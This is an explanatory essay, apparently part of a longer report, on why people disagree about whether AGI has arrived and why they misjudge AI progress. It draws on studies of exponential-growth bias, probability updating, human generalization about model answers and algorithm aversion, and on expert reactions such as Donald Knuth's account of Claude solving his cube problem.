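The results call for some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and acknowledges that others still need to repeat it. The test claim also refers to "many" tasks, which is easy to satisfy when counting tasks but nearly irrelevant to any other measure, so some of the disagreement was built into the claim's wording.

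Astra is a partial test of the paper's main prediction, that evidence about capabilities won't be enough to end the dispute. When Aguilera Briones scored the skill-acquisition family of definitions, the best competition entry on the ARC puzzles had reached 24%. After Astra, a flat "no" under those definitions is much harder to defend. Better evidence can therefore change the answer within a family, but it can't settle which family to use.

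### Driving towards the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared progress towards AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region's border is vague, but that only matters when a driver gets close. Someone leaving New York can tell the direction and rough distance without knowing whether Santa Cruz counts. On this view, a vague definition of AGI did little harm in 2015, when no system was close to meeting any plausible definition, and disagreement like that over Astra should be expected as systems get closer.

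Others think AGI was never a definite goal. The AI Now Institute, which describes AGI as a mythology, says that companies like OpenAI adopted the term as shorthand for machines that would rival and then surpass people, and later made it central to their marketing. Information Age reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against.

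Irving's comparison is a good answer to the strongest version of this view. Many useful words have vague borders, and a term that helps to sell something can still have a meaning. The concept of AGI isn't empty, because it has clear cases at both ends. Nobody thinks Deep Blue was AGI, and few people would deny the label to a machine that passed every row of the table and could also make coffee.

The comparison is weaker as a guide to distance, because it assumes that all the plausible borders lie close together. Santa Cruz is about 60 miles from San Francisco, a small fraction of a drive of nearly 3,000 miles. The proposed borders of AGI may be much further apart. Agüera y Arcas thinks we crossed one years ago. In an expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people is 2047, but the full automation of labour doesn't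 reach even odds until 2116, 69 years later. Some of that gap probably comes from how the survey worded its questions, since the two outcomes sound so similar.

A car is also in only one place at a time, while Astra may be past the border in mathematics and far short of it in memory. If Irving's picture is right, the unknowns and fails in the table should become passes within a few model generations of one another. If some change soon and others take decades, people have been using "AGI" to mean several different milestones.

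## Why reported progress rarely changes how close AGI seems

People who agree on a definition of AGI still have to judge how far away it is. Reports of progress often do little to change that judgement, but seeing a system in action can change it much more. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a pattern in which a company releases a better model, people play with it, and many who weren't worried about AI become much more worried. He noticed the same thing in himself. He had followed the research for years and expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the models of early 2023, because his gut feeling hadn't caught up with what he knew.

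There are several reasons why someone might read about progress and not feel that AGI is any closer. Some are mistakes and some aren't.

### Compounding growth looks slow until late

Suppose AI models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. They would reach a working month, about 167 hours, after a little over seven doublings, or about 30 months. Halfway through that period, at 15 months, they would have reached only about 13 hours. Someone who extended a straight line through the one-hour and 13-hour points would expect about 25 hours at 30 months, not 167.

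All of this assumes that the trend holds. If each doubling took six months instead of four, month-long tasks would be about 44 months away. (Measured time horizons, the real version of this figure, come up in a later section.)

Since at least 1975, psychologists have studied how badly people extrapolate exponential growth. That year, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue short series of numbers. A typical series in this research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one number per year. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the number five years after the last should be about 22,000. Ninety percent of the people in the 1975 study guessed less than half the correct value.

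A follow-up, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), summarised those answers with a formula. If the true series multiplies by *e*^*b* each year, people answer as if it multiplied by α*e*^(β*b*). Here α reflects how willing someone is to give large answers, and β is the share of the true growth exponent they take into account. For most people β was about 0.20 when they read numbers and 0.04 when they read a graph. With α set to 1, someone with a β of 0.20 would continue the series above to about 400, and someone with a β of 0.04 would continue it to about 180.

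Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers cited it for decades without checking it. So it would be unwise to rely on those exact values. But the tendency to guess too low also appears in later experiments with other designs.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, questioned 227 people in March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about exponential growth. Nearly all were students at Swiss universities, and the study excluded students of mathematics, physics and similar subjects. Participants imagined a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimated, without a calculator, how many there would be after 30 days. One group received the growth rate as a daily percentage and the other as a doubling time.

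| Growth | True number of cases | Median guess from the daily rate | Median guess from the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |

People guessed much better when they were given doubling times. The median guess was slightly too high in the slow case but still only about a quarter of the true number in the fast case, probably because the fast case has ten doublings in 30 days and the slow case has fewer than four. The task-length example has just over seven doublings, so people who hear that AI is "doubling every four months" would probably guess better than people who hear a monthly percentage, but many would still guess too low.

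Knowing about the bias isn't enough to remove it. In both groups, more than 80% of the participants thought that most of the others had guessed too low, but people are worse at spotting the problem in themselves. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, reports that participants who were paid according to their performance strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

Timmers and Wagenaar found that inverting the series worked better. They gave students at Utrecht shrinking series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and asked for the value five years later, which in this example is 3. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. One likely reason is that most of the decrease happens early, in the values people are shown.

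The task-length example can also be expressed as the number of separate assignments a person has to give a model to fill a working month. That number is 167 if the model can work for an hour at a time, and it falls as the tasks get longer.

| Share of the 30 months elapsed | Task length in hours | Assignments per working month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 167 |
| One quarter | 3.6 | 46 |
| Half | 13 | 13 |
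| Three quarters | 46 | 3.6 |
| All | 167 | 1 |

At the halfway point, the model has reached 8% of the target length, but fewer than 10% of the assignments remain. If the trend holds, month-long tasks are 15 months away, which is sooner than the first figure alone would suggest to a reader and later than the second would.

More frequent reports may not help either. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 psychology students the same growth from 3 to 148 in three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three. The researchers had expected this, because more numbers mean smaller steps between them. Applying this to AI companies, which release many small updates, each only a little better than the last, is a guess, since the students saw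 all the numbers at once and were not following the news for two years.

Charts can also hide growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a 2021 experiment with 122 participants, people underestimated an epidemic most when the chart had an ordinary linear scale and the epidemic was already well advanced.

In these experiments, the researchers told people, in one form or another, that the growth would continue, so a low answer was an error. Nobody can promise that the growth in AI will continue. A person who expects models to handle 25-hour tasks in 30 months may be making the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria described, or may have good reasons to expect a slowdown. To find out which, we can ask what the figure would be *if* the trend continued. Someone who answers "about 170 hours, but I don't think it will continue" has no growth bias, and the argument with that person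 should be about chips, money and data.

### Scores that mean little to most readers

Astra scored 97.6% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4. If an earlier model had scored 50%, a mathematician who had spent days stuck on one of the newly solved problems would have a vivid idea of the difference. Most other people would learn that AI had gone from very good at hard mathematics to extremely good at it, and they already thought computers were good at mathematics. They wouldn't know whether the newly solved problems were much harder than the earlier ones, or whether solving them took insight or a lot of calculation.

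Non-specialists can judge an AI system's failures much more easily than its most impressive successes, which they have to take on trust. In one early result on the Remote Labor Index, for example, the client asked for an eight-minute video and got eight seconds, which anyone can see is wrong. This gives non-specialists a lopsided picture, and it could also help explain why a sceptic like Toby Walsh appeals to trivial failures while OpenAI publishes benchmark scores.

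Research on decisions offers some evidence that people treat written information and their own experience differently. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people chose between gambles. Some read the possible payoffs and their odds, while others learned about the gambles by drawing outcomes from them. When an outcome was rare, the people who had read the odds tended to choose as if it were more likely than it was. Those who had drawn outcomes tended to choose as if it were less likely, partly because a small number of draws often misses a rare outcome. An outcome that happens 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of never appearing in ten draws.

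But this description–experience gap applies to AI only up to a point. Everyone in those experiments understood the payoffs, because they were sums of money, whereas a person who reads a FrontierMath score doesn't know what a success consists of. Experience can also be less reliable than a published figure, so the gap is no reason to trust it over reports. Someone who gives a model ten invoices to process and sees no mistakes could easily miss a 5% error rate, which would be disastrous over a year.

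Carlsmith writes that in a war he would trust the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means, even if a journalist has the accurate count. Similarly, a benchmark is better for measuring how often a model succeeds, but people can learn more about what a success is worth by trying the model on work they know.

### Changing the standard after a machine meets it

Even a reader who fully understands a result may decide that it never showed intelligence. AI researchers have long complained about this habit, which they call the "AI effect". For example, people once treated chess as a test of intelligence, but it lost much of that status after machines mastered it.

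In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin used the name for something slightly different, which they studied in five experiments with 5,111 participants in all. They sorted 20 human attributes by whether people thought AI could share them. People thought AI could use logic and language, but saw having a personality or holding beliefs as distinctively human. In the main test, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the rest read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships, as more essential than the tree readers did.

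This is good evidence that news about AI can change what people say matters about being human, but weaker evidence about AGI, because participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence or how soon machines will have it. A person could decide that morality is the core of humanity and still think AGI will arrive next year. The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people had read an article. People may get used to AI advances and stop changing their view of humanity in response, a possibility raised in a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP).

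People can also have good reasons to change a standard, such as learning that a test is weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose researchers expect 90% of general systems and only 10% of narrow ones to pass a test. A pass would then multiply the odds that a system is general by nine. Later, they discover that narrow systems can often pass by training on thousands of similar puzzles, and that the real figure for narrow systems is 60%. A pass now multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that ARC-AGI-1 had been less informative than people had hoped.

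An honest revision is easier to recognise because it weakens the evidence from failures as well as passes. If narrow systems often pass a test, failing it is weaker evidence that a system is narrow. In this example, a failure divided the odds that a system is general by nine before the revision, but divides them by only four afterwards. Someone who spent years citing a model's failures on a test, then calls the test meaningless once a model passes, is being defensive unless they admit that the failures meant less too.

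Carlsmith also describes the reverse. In 2018 he overheard someone sympathetic to worries about AI say, more or less, that evidence could make them more concerned but only abstract arguments could make them less concerned. He thinks this is just as illegitimate.

He also suggests a less defensive reason why a milestone can fail to impress people. They imagine that advanced AI will arrive in a futuristic world. When an AI wins a mathematics contest while they are sitting in the same apartment as always, it seems that this can't be what they had in mind. Their standard hasn't changed, and they still think such an achievement would be a sign of advanced AI, but they don't recognise it in such an ordinary setting.

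### Carlsmith's argument for changing one's mind early

Carlsmith argues that if people can predict that they will find AI more convincing when they see it, they should be partly convinced already. His essay is about the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but the reasoning also applies to how soon AGI will arrive.

It depends on a principle of probability. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing some new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. For a claim *H* and a possible observation *E*:

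$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H\mid E) + P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E)$$

In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42%. If they go by gut feeling and say 10%, they are ignoring what they already expect to happen.

Suppose an accountant puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 10%. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that she will see an AI do the hardest part of her job within two years, and she knows this would raise her estimate to 40%. These numbers are inconsistent, so she has to change at least one of them. Even if not seeing it would lower her estimate to zero, her estimate today should be 24% (60% of 40%). She needn't raise it all the way to 40%, because she may never see an AI do that work.

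The same principle limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. An estimate should never have more than a 50% chance of later doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold. The accountant's estimate can have at most a 25% chance of rising from 10% to 40%, but she has put that chance at 60%.

Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. He had published a report that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that if he ever met such an AI, he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, so the 5% was too low.

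A person can still consistently expect their estimate to rise. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them slightly more confident. The small chance of a large drop in confidence balances the large chance of a small increase, so the average change is zero, as the principle requires.

### Where the argument fails

The accountant can also correct her numbers by deciding that 40% would be an overreaction. Someone with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith accepts this and says that whether to trust the later estimate is a judgement call. He usually trusts his future self, who will have more information.

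By this argument, the accountant has to change one of her numbers. For AGI, which one depends on what she expects to see. If an AI does her real work for a month, including the awkward cases, her later estimate deserves a lot of weight. It deserves much less if a salesperson shows her one polished example, and then she should lower the 40% and can keep the 10%.

The principle also works only for claims with a fixed date, such as "AGI by 2040", and not for claims like "AGI is close". A person who expects AGI in 2040 will think in 2026 that it is 14 years away, and in 2036 that it is four years away. AGI will seem much closer by then, but the person has no reason to feel that way now, since the forecast hasn't changed.

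Finally, progress may be more impressive than people predicted. If the accountant expected an AI that could do her tax work with help, and it also found a fraud she had missed for years, she can reasonably raise her estimate by more than she planned, though she should have allowed for that possibility beforehand.

### Why a sceptic might ignore announcements

People have long predicted or announced machines with human-level abilities, from Herbert Simon's forecast in 1958 to Jensen Huang's two declarations in 2026. A sceptic can reasonably say that an announcement is weak evidence if people would make it whether or not it was true. Suppose that executives would announce AGI in 80% of the years when it had arrived and in 60% of the years when it hadn't. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI has arrived should raise that estimate to only 13% after hearing an announcement.

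This is the best defence of people who seem unmoved by reported progress, and it doesn't depend on any of the biases described above. But it applies to sources that have been unreliable, and is much weaker against results that outsiders have checked. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, had no reason to flatter OpenAI when it tested Astra. A sceptic who dismisses Astra's score because Simon was wrong in 1958 is treating a measurement as if it were a forecast. The sceptic can fairly doubt what the score implies about AGI, but that takes a separate argument about the test.

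A sceptic should also be able to say what they expect to happen next. Carlsmith argues that people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely by 2040 should usually expect to become more doubtful as the years pass without it. If they instead expect each new model to make them a bit less sceptical, they are probably underestimating the chance of AGI by then.

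Carlsmith describes an exception, using an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, they will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%, even though they still expect to survive. A sceptic about AGI could be in a similar position. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that progress will stall by 2030, which would rule out AGI by 2040, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 if it doesn't, her estimate today is 12%. She should expect it to rise to 20% if progress hasn't stalled by 2030. If it rises to 60% instead, something else must also have persuaded her, and she should ask whether she could have anticipated it.

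## How people infer overall ability from the tasks they have seen

Nobody can watch an AI system do everything, so people judge it from the few tasks they have seen or read about. They judge other people the same way, and it usually works. For example, someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions.

Suppose a tutor thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths, and knows how often each kind of student gets a question right. The last two columns give the tutor's new estimate of the chance that the student is strong.

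| | Strong student | Weak student | Estimate after a right answer | Estimate after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Hard question | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

A tutor learns most about a student's ability from a right answer to a hard question or a wrong answer to an easy one. This reasoning is sound for students but can be badly wrong for machines.

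### Why human difficulty is a poor guide to AI

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. A common explanation of this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that perception and movement evolved over millions of years and now work without conscious effort, so they seem easy. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard even when each step is simple.

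Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers is an extreme case of a task people are bad at. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, points out that it takes only a few million simple operations, but a person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes. He puts chess somewhere in between, because it rewards both strategic judgement, which some people are quite good at, and checking thousands of lines of play, which nobody does well.

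Newman's February 2025 essay gives an example of each kind of surprise. The latest models at the time could solve about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, where a typical adult might not solve any. Yet OpenAI spent about $2,900 per puzzle to get a high score on ARC-AGI-1, even though Newman could usually see the key idea of a puzzle in five to ten seconds.

Newer models have surpassed both results, so a person who has learned where one model fails may be wrong about the next one. But models' abilities are still uneven, as the first ARC-AGI-3 scores and Astra's mixed results showed.

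### What one answer suggests about another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the "human generalization function", their term for how people use an answer they have seen to form a belief about another question. They showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. Then they showed how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two AI benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Participants recruited online made 18,972 of these judgements. The survey didn't name any model, so a product's reputation couldn't affect the answers directly.

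For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This is reasonable, since they can learn little about arithmetic ability from an answer about a television sitcom. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which ones would change people's minds, and then used more of those. People's inferences were consistent enough to predict. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which had about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right.

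Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted, as the tutor would, that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would.

This reasoning failed for Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. People who saw it answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed a nearly identical problem. It correctly answered a question about David Hume's theory of morality, but couldn't tell whether it was worse to stab someone or to take away a son's games for skipping school.

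### Why a better model can be harder to judge

Vafa and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One can do all arithmetic and nothing else. The other can do all arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user might rely on the first model only for arithmetic, where it is always right. The same user might see the second model solve a multivariable problem and trust it with all three kinds of question. If the user asks equal numbers of each, the more capable model will be wrong a third of the time.

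To find out whether this happens with real models, they scored people's expectations with this formula:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it will be correct, and α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. When α is 1, right and wrong answers count equally, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. When α is 99, the score suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers rescaled the results so that perfect expectations would score 1. These are the scores for four of the eight models they tested:

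| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when the stakes were low and worst when they were high. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

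This is plausible, but the difference is small. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would, on average, have given it a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions, and the figure for the much weaker Alpaca is about the same. The scores come from a sample of only 500 pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would have thought.

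The low scores for every model are more striking. Someone who ignored the evidence and always said "50%" would score 0.5 in every column. That beats the estimated human expectations for all eight models when a user needs to be at least 90% sure.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the tasks that people find hard, a tendency they call "human projection". They collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT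 would solve it.

They then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. On average, participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. For a person, they expected about 85% and 30%. Participants therefore assumed that problems harder for people would also be harder for ChatGPT, though they expected only about half as large a drop in its success rate. As a result, they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

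Seeing one of ChatGPT's answers didn't correct this assumption. When it solved a problem, participants became more confident that it would also solve another, and their confidence rose by about 13 percentage points more if the solved problem was among the hardest than if it was among the easiest. When it failed, their confidence fell by about 5 points more if the failed problem was easy. (Both figures follow from the study's regression estimates.)

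The participants had seen only a few examples of ChatGPT's work, none related to these problems. When people have nothing better to go on, a problem's difficulty for humans is a sensible first guess at its difficulty for ChatGPT, so it would be harsh to call the participants irrational. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the pattern partly to a lack of information.

A further experiment gave participants much more information. They chose between an AI and a human for each of 60 problems and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, each participant chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was the human for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

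Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw it presented as a "black box" with no human features.

| Final choice | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| Human for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 55% | 73% |

More than half of each group made the best choice, so people can learn that an AI's abilities are uneven. But a third of the people in the Morgan group gave Morgan every task, even after 60 chances to see how it and the humans did. That mistake lost them only about one right answer in 20 here.

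The evidence for the second row is also weaker than for the first. In an earlier and larger sample of 309 people, the black box again reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" before collecting the second sample.

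### How absurd mistakes affect trust

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested reactions to a real product, Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData that matches each user's question to a library of answers that people have checked. Dewey is usually helpful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a good answer to a different one. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where to install the seat or discuss the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

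The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers, but other parents had rated one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other. In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each read three helpful conversations followed by two failures, which were reasonable for 451 of them and unreasonable for the other 454.

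Both kinds of failure lowered participants' opinion of Dewey, but the drop in how often they expected it to be right was 80% larger after the unreasonable failures, and the drop in trust was 75% larger. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about six) used it. These numbers are so small that the choice of link is much better evidence than later use.

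Confusing car seats with baby food would suggest a serious problem in a human adviser, but in Dewey it suggests only that the matching software measures similarity differently than people do. An absurd mistake can even be less harmful than a reasonable one, because the user is more likely to notice it.

### Abandoning a better forecaster

People reacted strongly to machines' mistakes long before chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers and used real MBA students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They could earn money for accurate forecasts, and chose in advance whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw how the model did on 15 students, some saw how they did themselves, some saw both, and some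 saw neither.

The model was better than people in all five studies. In one task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Most people who had seen the model compared with a human did not choose it, although 83% of that group had seen it do better.

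In the first study, people who had seen only the model's results were also less confident in it, rating their confidence at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen neither its results nor their own. Seeing their own, larger errors made no significant difference to people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

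In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of experiments on statistical forecasts, the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the original team of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. So refusing to use a model doesn't always mean that someone thinks it is bad at the task. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human, but most still chose the human.

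People also sometimes expect too much of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. Each task had an easy and a difficult version, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants also expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems. The two studies measure different things, since an AI can answer a simple question correctly and still save no time. But neither result fits a general bias against machines. It seems more likely that people start with high expectations for easy tasks and react strongly when an AI fails one.

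Most of these experiments used statistical models or language models from 2023, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems. If newer models rarely fail at tasks that people find easy, expecting them to do well on those tasks is no longer a mistake. But the remaining failures will be more surprising, and people may infer more from them.

### Two opposite mistakes about AGI

People may judge an AI as if it were a person with a single level of ability. Someone who hears that an AI has solved a research problem in mathematics may assume that it could also keep a company's accounts, since almost any mathematician could learn to. Someone who sees an AI miscount the letters in a word may assume that it can't be trusted with a contract, since no competent lawyer would make that mistake. The first person concludes that AGI is here and the second that it is nowhere near, though they may be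 looking at the same model. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes similar consequences in everyday use, where some people rely too much on a chatbot for legal or mental health advice and others ignore AI tools that could help them.

Seeing both results doesn't help if a person lets them cancel out. Suppose the tutor's student solves a hard problem and then fails an easy one. A strong student would do this 3% of the time (60% of 5%), and so would a weak student (10% of 30%), so the tutor's estimate is back at 50%. But the result was very unlikely for either kind of student, so the tutor should suspect another explanation, such as copying.

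An AI system's successes may instead have little to do with what people find hard. If such a system gets 80% of all questions right, about what ChatGPT scored in Dreyfuss and Raux's study, it will solve a hard problem and fail an easy one 16% of the time (80% of 20%), more than five times as often as either student. This combination is good evidence that the system's abilities don't fit on a human scale, but much weaker evidence about whether they are good enough for AGI.

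A foolish mistake, like the trivial failures Toby Walsh expects of Astra, rules out AGI only if AGI must match people at every task. Such a mistake doesn't show how well the system does at anything else, or how long the problem will take to fix.

Dreyfuss and Raux also built a mathematical model of a firm that makes this mistake while AI keeps improving. The firm adopts AI too late because it treats weakness at some tasks as weakness at all of them. Once the AI is good enough to change the firm's mind, the firm uses it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. Beliefs about AGI could follow the same course, with people dismissing AI for years because of its silly mistakes and then, after one impressive success, believing it can do anything. That is a guess, since the model is about firms assigning work, but it would explain how someone could go from underestimating AI to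 overestimating it without changing how they reason.

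## What changes when AI surpasses experts in a field one knows

People who know a field well should be better than most at judging what an AI has done in it. Hence the popular claim that people grasp how far AI has come only when it beats the experts in a field they know well enough to judge. In the August 2026 essay *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, a physicist writes that scholars seem to be sceptical until AI gets to their own field, a pattern he calls "a meme at this point". After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, Go players could say that their game was too complex for a computer, until DeepMind's AlphaGo proved them wrong. After AlphaFold, scientists in other fields could say that it had relied on a mass of carefully labelled protein structures, and that they had no similar data.

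The proposed explanation is that an expert can tell how hard a problem was, whether the solution copies a known one, and who had already tried and failed, while anyone else has to take these things on trust.

### Donald Knuth's cube

Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had been working on a problem for several weeks when he learned in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. His account, *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), begins with "Shock! Shock!"

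A small version of the problem uses a cube of 27 points, three along each edge. Each point has three arrows, one to the next point along each dimension, and an arrow that would leave the cube wraps around to the opposite side. The task is to divide the 81 arrows into three round trips that each visit every point once. Knuth had solved this version and wanted a rule for all larger sizes. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for cubes with 4 to 16 points along each edge, but no general rule.

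Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own words. Claude wrote and ran one program after another, and on its 31st attempt, after about an hour, it found a rule that works for every odd side *m*. Number the points along each edge from 0 to *m* − 1, so that every point has coordinates *i*, *j* and *k*, and let *s* be the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*. One of the three trips then follows these instructions, where "raise" means adding one, or going back to 0 from *m* − 1:

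- If *s* is 0, raise *i* when *j* is *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *k*.
- If *s* is between 0 and *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* is *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *j*.
- If *s* is *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* is 0, and otherwise raise *j*.

A reader can check by hand that this works for 27 points. Knuth proved that it works for every odd side length. Part of his proof uses the fact that, in one layer of the cube, *k* goes up by two each time the trip passes a point where *s* is 0. Counting by twos around a circle reaches every place if the number of places is odd, but misses half of them if it is even.

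Knuth saw merit in the log of Claude's early attempts, which would look to most people like a string of failures. He called the third attempt "really impressive" because Claude had recognised the arrows as a known type of mathematical object and described a path across a flat version of the grid for every size at once. He also saw that a pattern in the fourth attempt wasn't new, because it was a classical sequence he had covered in an earlier volume of his own book. Later he worked out that exactly 760 rules of the same general kind work for all odd sides. He looked at several and found none nicer than Claude's.

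Knuth also reported that Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and keep reminding it to record its progress. When Stappers asked it to go on to cubes with even sides, it got stuck and eventually couldn't write and run its programs correctly. But by March 6 another friend of Knuth's had used GPT-5.4 Pro to produce a 14-page proof for even sides of eight or more, which Knuth called "apparently flawless".

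Knuth's account fits the popular claim well. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days", and Mindplex's *AI math shocks Donald Knuth with joy* (2026) quotes him saying that AI had "greatly surprised me for the first time". However, those opinions are about automatic deduction and creative problem solving. He makes no claim about AGI, and he ends by asking readers not to write to him about any of this, so that he can return to subjects he is more qualified to discuss.

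### How much warning experts get

AlphaGo, a program that could only play Go, completely changed how Lee Sedol thought about the game. Lee, one of the strongest players of his generation, predicted that he would win their March 2016 match 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. He had judged the program by games it had played five months earlier, and it had improved a great deal since then. Lee later said that one of its moves had persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative and did more than calculate probabilities. When he retired in 2019, he explained that even the best human player now faced an opponent that nobody could defeat.

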